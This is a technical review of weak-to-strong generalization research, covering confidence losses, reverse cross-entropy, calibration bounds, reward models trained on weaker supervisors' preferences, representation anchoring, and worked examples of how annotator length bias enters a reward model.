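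Dropping the half-and-half rule brings a different risk, that the student answers "yes" to everything. With a fixed threshold of one half and $\alpha = 0.75$, it could give a probability of 1 where the hard label is "yes" and 0.75 where it is "no". Every prediction would then equal its mixed target, so training would not change it. The half-and-half rule prevents this by forcing some answers to be "no".

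In practice, the balancing rule had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets, though it made a significant difference in a few. Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler confidence terms, one that rewards distance from $p = 0.5$ and one based on entropy. These terms had helped in preliminary tests with linear probes, but in fine-tuning they generally did less well than the main loss, and Burns and colleagues report that they failed on highly unbalanced data and in runs without the rule. It is less clear whether the main loss fails as badly in those cases, although the batch of 32 shows why it could.

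For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the proportion of "yes" answers among the supervisor's predictions. This works if the supervisor gets the overall proportion right, even if it mislabels individual examples. A supervisor that predicts "yes" too often biases the student through both the threshold and the labels. For example, human annotators who flag too many messages as abusive would cause the student to do the same, even with messages it was confident were harmless.

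They also tested a version without a threshold, which sets the target proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. If the supervisor's probability for "yes" is 0.3 and the student's is 0.9, the products are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no", which normalize to a target of about 0.79 for "yes". In early experiments, this version improved on plain training for two tasks but performed much worse than the main loss.

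### Tests with smaller gaps

In the most direct independent test, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B with $\alpha = 0.5$. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a t-test). A rank-based test gave p = 0.079.

The number of wins appears to be stronger evidence of a difference than the p-values. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests also depend on the size of each difference, so their weaker results imply that the losses on the remaining five datasets were large compared with the typical gain. Some of the datasets are also closely related, including two versions of the same science questions, so together they provide less evidence than 21 independent trials would.

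Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, or roughly 256 times the compute by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. The jump from 25% to nearly 80% came with a compute gap of seven orders of magnitude, so this result is not a failed replication of it. EleutherAI located its pair of models on the original chart and found that the confidence loss made little difference there either. The team cautions that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

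The two teams also used different metrics. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that the student scores a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't reflect any part of the original gain in accuracy that came from a better cutoff between "yes" and "no".

EleutherAI also tried two alternatives, but neither was convincingly better than plain training. One used the entropy term, and the other trained only on examples the student was unsure about.

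*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) found that adding a confidence term modestly improved the student's results on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. With a supervisor of 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 70.4% and performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 0.22 to 0.30. The result comes from one dataset with 1,000 test examples, so it supports a small benefit at this scale but is weak evidence of how large that benefit is.

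The effect of a confidence term also depends on what the supervisor is meant to teach. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a weaker model taught GPT-4o-mini to answer in a particular style. The researchers couldn't change the training loss of a closed model, so they imitated the confidence loss by giving each question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. This improved accuracy over plain weak training, but less of the style carried over. Giving weight to the student's own answers helps preserve what it already knows, but makes it harder to teach new knowledge or behavior. That is useful when the student learned the relevant fact in pretraining, but for a house style or a new policy on abusive messages, the supervisor may be the only source of the right answer.

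A supervisor may also have to label material unlike anything it has trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this with photographs corrupted in 19 ways. On 11 of the 19, plain training left the student less accurate than its supervisor. They then developed a method that trains on several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. They report a 55% improvement over the best alternative on image tasks with such shifts, and the alternatives included the confidence loss.

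The tasks have become harder since 2023. Wen and colleagues built three yes-or-no tasks, on chat preferences, mathematics and code, that a model could not solve by recalling its pretraining data. Most of the existing methods they tuned by hand recovered only about 0.2 of the gap. They did not test the confidence loss, so whether it would do better on such tasks is unknown.

### Reversing the cross-entropy

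Another way to weaken the pull of a bad label is to swap the two arguments of the cross-entropy, so that the student's probabilities weight the logarithms of the supervisor's:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,w) = -\left[\,p\log w + (1-p)\log(1-w)\,\right].$$

The pull on the student's log-odds is then $p(1-p)\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the student's probability $p$ is 0.5 and almost vanishes when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The logarithm is zero when the weak label $w$ is 0.5. For a weak label of 0.3, the two losses compare as follows.

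| Student's $p$ | Pull with plain cross-entropy | Pull with reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 0.95 | −0.65 | −0.04 |

Plain and reverse cross-entropy pull an undecided student toward the label with almost equal strength. When the student confidently disagrees with the label, plain cross-entropy pulls strongly and reverse cross-entropy hardly pulls at all. But reverse cross-entropy never moves the target toward the student's prediction, whereas the confidence loss can push an unsure student away from the label. Reverse cross-entropy also can't use hard labels directly, because $\log 0$ is infinite, so a single human choice would first have to become something like 0.05 or 0.95.

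*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reverse cross-entropy with the plain version on pairs of chatbot replies, with small models supervising larger ones. With GPT-2 models, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the plain version in 10 of 12 settings. Reverse KL divergence, a closely related loss, beat its plain counterpart in all 12. It equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy, so it is lowest when the student matches the label exactly. With Pythia models, the reverse losses outperformed the plain ones in only 7 of 12 settings, little better than chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia supervisors' labels were less noisy, which left less room for improvement.

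They also added the confidence term, which improved the students only slightly. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 because a threshold computed from each batch is unstable when batches hold only 16 examples. At 0.2, a student's "yes" can overrule a supervisor's "no" only if the supervisor's label is above 0.375, which is close to undecided. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about how the term would perform at 0.5 or 0.75. Reverse cross-entropy still consistently beat plain cross-entropy when both included the confidence term.

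For reverse KL divergence, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer, that the student could represent the truth exactly, and that its possible predictors form a convex set, which means it also contains any average of two of them. If the student can copy the supervisor perfectly, the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero, much as happened with the linear probes.

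Convexity is a doubtful assumption for classifiers. As Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, point out, the step that converts a model's scores into probabilities usually breaks it. They derive a similar inequality without it, at the price of an extra error term:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement} + \epsilon.$$

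These quantities are averages over many possible training runs. The term $\epsilon$ is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. So disagreement helps if the student has averaged away the quirks of one supervisor, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the possible supervisors share.

The analysis by Xu and colleagues also suggests that a student is more likely to outperform its supervisor when its predictions have low entropy, which gives the confidence loss some theoretical support. They report that combining plain and reverse cross-entropy consistently improved students in their experiments. But low entropy can't be sufficient, since a confidently wrong student has it too. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme noise or biases in the supervisor's predictions. This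 can happen because, under the formula, a label of 0.6 pushes the student's prediction past 0.6 towards certainty.

### Whether the student's confidence means anything

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's calibration error can't be very different from its supervisor's if their predictions are close. For two possible answers, their bound becomes

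$$\left|\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D}},$$

where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the supervisor's and the student's predictions. The bound is loose. Even a small divergence of 0.01 permits a difference of about 0.10, twice the calibration error of the smallest supervisors in their experiments (0.042 and 0.049).

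Yao and colleagues found that larger students tended to be less well calibrated after plain training on pairs of chatbot replies. Training for more epochs brought students closer to their supervisors, which improved their calibration but lowered their accuracy. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. A high-capacity student can evidently learn most of its supervisor's mistakes while still making some of its own.

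They did not test the confidence loss, but its targets suggest that it makes calibration worse. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were well calibrated overall, so a label of 0.6 should mean that "yes" is right about 60% of the time. If the student predicts "yes", the mixed target is 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.75$. The loss adds this extra confidence whether or not the student has information the supervisor lacks, which is the only thing that would justify it. At $\alpha = 0.75$, no target falls between 0.25 and 0.75, so a student that fits its targets exactly will assign at least 75% probability to every answer it gives, including its guesses. The student may still be highly accurate, but anyone using its probabilities to decide which human labels to check would first have to recalibrate them against clean labels.

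## Reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences

The confidence loss did best on questions that have a definite answer and had often appeared in the student's pretraining data. But which of two chatbot replies is better depends partly on what the labellers like. OpenAI's 2023 experiments included such comparisons, and the results were much poorer.

### The ChatGPT experiment

Burns and colleagues applied their usual setup to a mixture of the comparison datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They trained the larger model on the smaller model's soft labels for one epoch.

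The larger model usually recovered about 10% of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. The share recovered almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. On the language tasks, plain training often recovered more than half of the gap with the largest students. Bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a medium one that then supervises a large one, had helped on chess puzzles but did not improve the reward models.

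When the supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy on the human labels generally rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass. Stopping each run at its best point, judged by the human labels, typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the language tasks. Late overfitting therefore explains only a small part of the poor result, since perfect stopping would raise the share of the gap recovered from 10% to only about 15%.

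The 2023 paper reports confidence-loss results only for the language tasks, not for this one. In the post announcing the work, Burns and colleagues state that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data" but give no numbers, so it is unclear whether the loss left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The half-and-half threshold was probably not the obstacle. The threshold is meant for tasks where about half of the correct answers are "the first one", which is the case here if the two replies appear in random order.

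### Training on the replies first

Burns and colleagues did get better results when, before showing the student any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the replies in the comparison data word by word, as in pretraining. They included every reply, even those the labellers had ranked worst, so this step should not have revealed which ones people preferred. It was meant to make the features of chatbot replies more prominent inside the student, so that the student would have relevant features to draw on when it learned from the weak labels.

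The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same training. PGR also improved when the supervisors received it. Combining the extra training with early stopping based on the human labels brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results on language tasks and chess. Because that stopping rule needs clean labels, roughly 20–30% is a fairer estimate for the extra training alone.

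Some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models. If so, the student could have learned what good answers look like from writers better than itself, a form of the pretraining leak that Burns and colleagues worried about in their other tasks. They suggest avoiding this by collecting replies only from weaker models, but they did not test this.

### Six preference datasets

In the ChatGPT experiment, the training and test comparisons came from the same mixture of data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests whether a student that beats its supervisor on one set of preferences also does so on another. It uses six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

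| Dataset | Basis of the preference labels | Test pairs | Preferred reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choosing between two replies | 2,332 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 915 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on several qualities | 1,728 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choosing between two replies | 2,298 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which reply is safer | 1,222 | 38% |
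| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 973 | 34% |

For each dataset, the researchers repeated the 2023 design with two pairs of models. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. They then tested each student on its own dataset and, without training it on them, on the other two in the same category. This gives 12 tests on the student's own dataset and 24 transfer tests, with results averaged over three runs.

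The most useful measure here is the student's accuracy minus its supervisor's on the same test, in percentage points. PGR is unreliable here because it divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is very small. With Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling was only 0.08 points more accurate than the supervisor, so the confidence loss has a PGR above 1,500%.

| Student and training dataset | Own dataset, plain | Own dataset, confidence loss | Mean of other two, plain | Mean of other two, confidence loss |
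|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | −2.12 | +3.13 | +7.85 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | +3.13 | +2.23 | +4.79 | +4.29 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | +1.74 | +0.99 | +3.20 | +1.82 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | +3.26 | +0.99 | +1.40 |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 | +5.08 | +2.46 | +2.54 |
| Llama, RAIL | +1.03 | −1.34 | +2.24 | +0.56 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | −2.30 | +0.07 | +1.41 |
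| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | +0.45 | +1.72 | +5.36 | +5.85 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | −0.41 | −0.18 | +2.49 | +2.34 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | +0.05 | +1.29 | −1.12 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | +0.82 | +1.23 | +1.60 | +0.58 |
| Qwen, RAIL | −0.51 | −0.82 | +1.63 | +2.91 |

In the first row, the confidence loss left the Llama student 2.12 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 itself, while plain training put it 1.71 points above. On Anthropic Helpful, the confidence loss did better, with a gain of 8.06 points against 1.46 for plain training. The supervisor scored 53.0% there, barely above chance. The confidence-loss student reached 61.0%, the same as a Llama 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels.

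The confidence loss may have preserved the student's general ability to recognize a good reply but lost some of what was particular to HelpSteer3. That would match the earlier finding with GPT-4o-mini, where giving weight to the strong model's own answers preserved its knowledge but transferred less of the teacher's style.

The other rows do not consistently show this trade-off. When Llama trained on RAIL, the confidence loss did worse than plain training on all three datasets: −1.34 against +1.03 on RAIL, +0.79 against +2.44 on Anthropic Harmless, and +0.32 against +2.04 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Across the study, it beat plain training in 6 of the 12 tests on the student's own dataset and in 9 of the 24 transfer tests.

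The averages show much the same pattern. The study compares each student with a strong model trained on the original labels of the test dataset. On the datasets they were trained on, students trained with the confidence loss scored an average of 1.56 points below the strong model, and plainly trained students scored 1.01 points below it. On the other datasets, the gaps were 6.27 and 6.37 points, respectively. The confidence loss's 0.1-point advantage there comes entirely from the two transfer tests for Llama on HelpSteer3. Without them, plain training would lead by about 0.3 points.

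Many of the differences are small enough to be noise. The reversal on HelpSteer3 is 35 of 915 test pairs, and an accuracy near 75% on a test of that size has a standard error of 1.4 points. The difference on Anthropic Helpful, about 154 of 2,332 pairs, is much harder to attribute to sampling error. No reported standard deviation between runs exceeds 0.8 points, but the values 0.72 and 0.77 recur dozens of times, which is odd for spreads measured separately. The size of the test sets is therefore probably a better guide to the uncertainty. The study also gives no value for $\alpha$, the weight on the student's own answer. This matters because a low $\alpha$ prevents the student from overruling most firm labels, as the arithmetic for the language tasks showed.

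### Keeping the student's representations in place

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes protecting the features behind a student's current answers, whereas the confidence loss protects the answers themselves. As a language model reads a reply, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A reward model computes its score from the last layer's hidden states. The study's hypothesis is that pretraining gives these states features useful for judging replies in general, and that training on one dataset's weak labels pushes the states towards that dataset's peculiarities.

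The proposed method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before the weak labels. It measures how far the student's hidden states have moved from those of the copy:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{d\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert H_t(x,y)-H^{\text{ref}}_t(x,y)\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply of $T$ tokens, $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state, and $H$ and $H^{\text{ref}}$ are the hidden states of the student and the frozen copy. $D$ is therefore the average squared change per entry. For a pair of replies A and B, the full loss is

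$$L = \mathrm{CE}(w,p) + \lambda\left[D(x,A)+D(x,B)\right],$$

where $w$ is the weak label's probability for A, $p$ is the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is plain training. The penalty doesn't depend on which reply the student prefers, so it gives no reward for sticking to a wrong answer. The student can reverse any preference, provided that it does so without moving its features far.

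This also limits how much anchoring can reduce bias. With a very large $\lambda$, the hidden states could hardly change, so the student would mostly learn how to map them to a score. It would then be close to a linear probe, like the probes that copied their supervisors' mistakes almost completely when their features allowed it. If a pretrained model already represents the length of a reply, an anchored student can still use that feature when its labels reward length.

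The study compares anchoring with several simpler ways to restrain training. The table gives some results for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, again as points above the supervisor.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1.71 | +1.46 | +4.80 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | +8.06 | +7.64 |
| Early stopping, judged on HelpSteer3 | +2.47 | +3.80 | +6.26 |
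| Keeping the weights near their starting values | +2.69 | +4.16 | +9.03 |
| Anchoring | +3.57 | +8.19 | +7.93 |

Anchoring transferred about as well as the confidence loss and also improved on plain training when tested on data from the training dataset. But the researchers chose $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ using HelpSteer3, so the table shows results on the same dataset they used for tuning. They kept that value for all the other datasets. It was the weakest of the three penalties they tried, and performance rose each time they weakened the penalty, so an even smaller value might have done better.

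Averaged over all datasets and both model families, anchored students slightly exceeded the ceiling on their own datasets and finished 5.45 points below it on the others. They came closest to the ceiling in 11 of the 24 transfer tests, against 4 for plain training and 2 for the confidence loss. SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons for each annotation and the weak model chooses the label, came closest in the other 7. On its own datasets, however, SEAM averaged 8.73 points below the ceiling.

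The anchoring figures are somewhat uncertain because the study's tables disagree for 7 of the 36 tests. For those tests, the gain in the main table differs by 0.2 to 0.9 points from the gain implied by the accuracy table. These differences are too small to change the overall ranking, but some are as large as the advantages in individual tests.

Anchoring also failed in some cases. When the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring, it scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, while plain training almost matched the supervisor. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Weak labels can't be the whole explanation, because the same student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, also below the supervisor's 59.4%.

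A further test supports the idea that plain training makes useful features harder to reach. The researchers froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear probe to each, using the original preference labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was 60.0% accurate with the anchored student, 59.0% with the confidence-loss student and 55.1% with the plainly trained one. On UltraFeedback, the three accuracies were within one percentage point of one another. The researchers do not attribute every failure to transfer to changed representations, because the datasets also differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules.

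### Why preferences may be harder than classification

Burns and colleagues list the difference in results between their language tasks and their reward models as an open question. Random noise in the test labels can't produce a low PGR by itself, even though people often disagree about which reply is better. Random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ shrink every difference in accuracy between two models by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, just as they shrank the margin between labels in the earlier calculation. PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so the factor cancels. Noise makes PGR harder to measure precisely, but it should not lower a true value of 50% to 10%.

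A more plausible reason is that preference labels contain conventions that a student can't work out from general knowledge. A science question has the same answer whoever marks it, but one group of annotators may prefer brief replies and another may reward thoroughness. The preference-shift study gives some idea of how much this matters. Plainly trained students fell 6.37 points short on unfamiliar datasets, and students trained on the source dataset's original labels still fell 5.22 points short. Weak labels added only 1.15 points, or 1.05 with the confidence loss and 0.23 with anchoring. The 5.22 points reflect differences between datasets, both in what the labellers wanted and in the prompts and replies.

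If the main difficulty is learning the annotators' conventions, a confident student can contribute little. It may be able to identify the more accurate reply, but its confidence doesn't indicate whether these annotators prefer bullet points. A weak supervisor trained on human comparisons may have learned this, and a student that overrules it would lose the information.

Another possibility is that the student could judge the replies but its knowledge is hard to draw out. Training on the replies first helps even though it adds no preference labels, which supports this explanation. A more recent experiment by Wen and colleagues also supports it. On chat comparisons, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at best 0.23. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The agents had no access to the clean labels,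 but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so clean labels still guided the search. Even so, a student could evidently close most of the gap on this task without training on clean labels.

One of the methods the agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, shows what successful overruling requires. It first asks the untrained student to compare the two replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example, and combines that estimate with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers A and is right 80% of the time on such examples. If the student gives A only a 5% chance of being better, the corrected probability for A is

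$$\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.95}\approx 0.17,$$

so the student's opinion wins. If the student gives A a 45% chance, the result is about 0.77 and the label stands. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the estimate twice with the trained student's predictions.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between the two replies, like the 45% in the example, were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they only had it answer A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. The preferences may also have been slight because the replies differed mainly in matters of taste.

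These explanations suggest different remedies. Better questioning or training on the replies could help a student that has relevant knowledge it isn't using. A student that doesn't know its annotators' conventions needs more labels from those annotators. Existing experiments don't separate the two causes, and both could easily be present.

### What accuracy on held-out preferences leaves out

All of these results measure agreement with labels that the researchers treated as clean. In a preference dataset, those labels usually come from the same kind of annotator who supplied the training data. Suppose the annotators chose the better reply on 900 of 1,000 test pairs, and on the other 100 chose a worse reply because it was longer. A student that always picks the better reply scores 90%, while one that has also learned the annotators' bias toward length can score 100%. If the supervisor scores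 80% and the ceiling is 100%, the first student has a PGR of 0.5, even though it picks the better reply every time.

This limitation fully applies to the ChatGPT experiment, because its ceiling was a student trained directly on the human comparisons. The experiment could not show whether such a student overrules human mistakes or copies them. Some of the preferences that the weakly supervised students failed to recover may have been biases.

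Testing on another dataset helps only if its labellers don't share the bias. The preferred reply is more often the longer one in all three helpfulness datasets and the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets. Because *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests transfer only within each category, a student that learned from HelpSteer3 to favour longer replies would keep that advantage on both of the other helpfulness datasets. Always choosing the longer reply would be right on about 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic Helpful. The plainly trained Llama student scored 54.4% there, and the best students trained on HelpSteer3's weak labels with the confidence loss or anchoring reached about 61%. The study doesn't show that those students relied on length, but their accuracy doesn't rule it out. A test on pairs of equal length, or on pairs where careful checkers found the shorter reply better,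 would be more informative.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a student that does well on it has learned to agree with GPT-4, which may have its own biases. Neither doing well on UltraFeedback nor training with a small supervisor shows how a student would treat labels directly from people.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. A reward model counts as correct whether it scores the right reply higher by 0.1 or by 5. The confidence loss changes the gap even when the student and supervisor agree. If the weak label gives A a probability of 0.8 and the student already prefers A, the target reward gap in plain training is 1.39. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target probability becomes 0.9 and the gap 2.20. That difference would affect a chatbot trained to raise its reward, even though the reward model's accuracy would be the same.

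Reward models are ultimately used to select or shape new replies, but few of these experiments test that use. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement-learning step that follows reward modelling. The preference-shift study includes a small test in which each Llama reward model picked the best of four replies to UltraFeedback prompts. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored model picked the top-rated reply 48.9% of the time, the confidence-loss model 47.1% and the plainly trained model 45.2%, compared with about 25% for random picks. The order matches the pairwise results, but the ratings are again GPT-4's, and choosing among four existing replies is a weak test of a reward model. A chatbot in training can generate thousands of replies and drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of reply that were absent from the held-out comparisons.

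## A worked case of consistent labeller bias in a reward model

Reward models can overrate some replies because annotators share a bias toward them. A confident student model can remove that bias or strengthen it. A calculation on a single pair of replies shows when each happens, but it helps to know first how strong these biases are in real data.

### How large the biases are

Length is the best-measured bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Averages can understate how often labellers prefer the longer reply. In the three helpfulness datasets of the preference-shift study, they preferred it in 56% to 59% of pairs. If length were the only difference between the replies, a 59% preference rate would correspond to a reward gap of 0.36.

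Annotators' preference for longer replies also has limits. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that annotators tended to favour the longer reply when the lengths differed moderately and the shorter one when they differed greatly, though it describes these preferences as not very pronounced. Favouring length is also partly reasonable, since a longer reply may contain detail the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of removing length from the reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply.

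The same paper reports that matching the user's beliefs is also among the features that best predict which reply people prefer. The evidence that people prefer an assertive tone is less direct. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for confident wording, whether or not the content is correct, among the biases of reward models. This is weak evidence of how strongly people share that preference, because reward models can exaggerate human habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preferences for superficial features differ from people's, and traced the difference to patterns in the training data.

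An annotator's condition may also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, but they have not measured the effect. The nearest measurement is in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which studied a different task, checking annotations made by an AI system. It found that people had a weak tendency to save effort by reporting fewer errors, and that their attitudes to AI also affected their corrections.

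Annotators are not very consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. A person who chose one reply with 80% probability each time would produce that figure, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and two different people would probably agree less often.

### How a taste becomes part of the reward

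Let $q$ be the quality of a reply and $b$ the amount by which the annotators' taste raises or lowers its appeal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A + b_A) - (q_B + b_B)\big).$$

A reward model that scores every reply at $q + b$ fits these choices perfectly, and no number of these labels would let it separate $q$ from $b$.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what happens when only some labels are biased. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from annotators whose probability of choosing A has shifted by $\delta$, the overall probability moves from $p_0$ to $p_0 + f\delta$. The fitted reward gap then changes by

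$$\Delta r = \log\frac{p_0+f\delta}{1-p_0-f\delta} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In their example, a shift from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the gap. They also consider annotators who resemble one another because they work under the same conditions. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the expected shift. If annotators work entirely independently but have the same taste, they bias the reward just as much.

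The fit is exact only if the taste works like a fixed bonus for each reply. Suppose annotators instead add 1 to the longer reply, however small the difference in length. Then a long reply gains 1 over a medium one, and the medium one gains 1 over a short one. Scores that reproduce both bonuses must give the long reply a bonus of 2 over the short one, but the annotators give it only 1. The reversal that *Cheems* found for very large differences in length causes a similar problem. A reward model can only approximate tastes like these. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier corrections often assume the effect of length is linear.

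### One pair with two stable outcomes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the shorter of two replies is better by a reward of 0.6, so unbiased annotators would choose it with probability 0.65. The annotators' preference for length subtracts 1.0 from that gap, leaving −0.4, so they choose the shorter reply with probability 0.40. This bias is strong enough that they would choose the longer of two equally good replies 73% of the time.

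Plain training reproduces the gap of −0.4. The confidence loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ averages the label's probability with the student's own yes-or-no answer, so the result depends on which reply the student already scores higher.

| Case | Probability for the shorter reply | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased annotators | 0.65 | +0.60 |
| Plain training on biased labels | 0.40 | −0.40 |
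| Confidence loss, student leans to the longer reply | 0.20 | −1.38 |
| Confidence loss, student leans to the shorter reply | 0.70 | +0.85 |

A student that favours the longer reply ends up with a gap about three and a half times as large as the gap in the labels. A student that favours the shorter reply ranks the two replies correctly but overstates the difference.

The preference for the longer reply sustains itself at any value of $\alpha$, because the label points the same way. The preference for the shorter reply survives only if the mixed target stays above one half, which requires

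$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - 0.401}{1 - 0.401} \approx 0.165.$$

The example uses a soft label, but training on single clicks gives the same result if the student treats similar pairs alike and four clicks in ten favour the shorter reply.

The agreement rate between annotators would not reveal the bias, even though the bias reverses the majority's choice. Two annotators who judge this pair independently agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, compared with 54% without the bias.

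### What decides the student's lean

With the usual gradual increase to a final value of 0.5, $\alpha$ reaches 0.165 after about 6.6% of the run, or 66 steps out of 1,000. Until then, the target for the shorter reply is below one half whatever the student predicts, so the student is trained on the biased labels before its own predictions have enough weight to counteract them.

If a student starts with the correct gap of +0.6 and pairs like this one appear in every batch, the same labels can lead to different results depending on how fast it learns. If each step changes the gap by 0.05 times the pull of the loss, the gap falls to about 0.17 by step 66. It is still positive, so it then settles at +0.85. If each step changes the gap by 0.2 times the pull, it reaches zero after about 20 steps and ends at −1.38.

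A reward model's initial preferences may not be informative. To build a reward model, developers usually remove the part of a language model that predicts words and add a new scoring head. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a single new layer that outputs one number. If that layer starts with random weights, its first preferences have little to do with the language model's information about the replies. A high $\alpha$ at the first step would reinforce those accidental preferences.

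The gradual increase avoids this by letting the labels train the head first, but here the labels are biased. The student could still learn to prefer the shorter reply if it learned about quality from other pairs before it learned about length. That order seems doubtful, because students in Burns and colleagues' experiments with planted errors learned errors on the longest prompts especially quickly. It may be safer to ask the original language model which reply is better before adding the scoring head, as one method in Wen and colleagues' study did.

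### When the labels are right and the student is biased

Now give the same pair to unbiased annotators, who choose the shorter reply with probability 0.65. Suppose the student has picked up a taste for length elsewhere and prefers the longer one. Its answer outweighs the label when

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.646 < 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha > 0.226.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target for the shorter reply is 0.32 and the gap is −0.74. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.16 and the gap is −1.65. The student overrules a correct label and becomes more confident in its mistake as its own answer gets more weight.

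In this case the gradual start helps, because the correct labels have more influence than the student's predictions for about the first 9% of training when the final $\alpha$ is 0.5. A higher learning rate also helps, although it did harm when the labels were biased. A developer who doesn't know whether the labels or the student are biased therefore cannot choose these settings from the loss alone.

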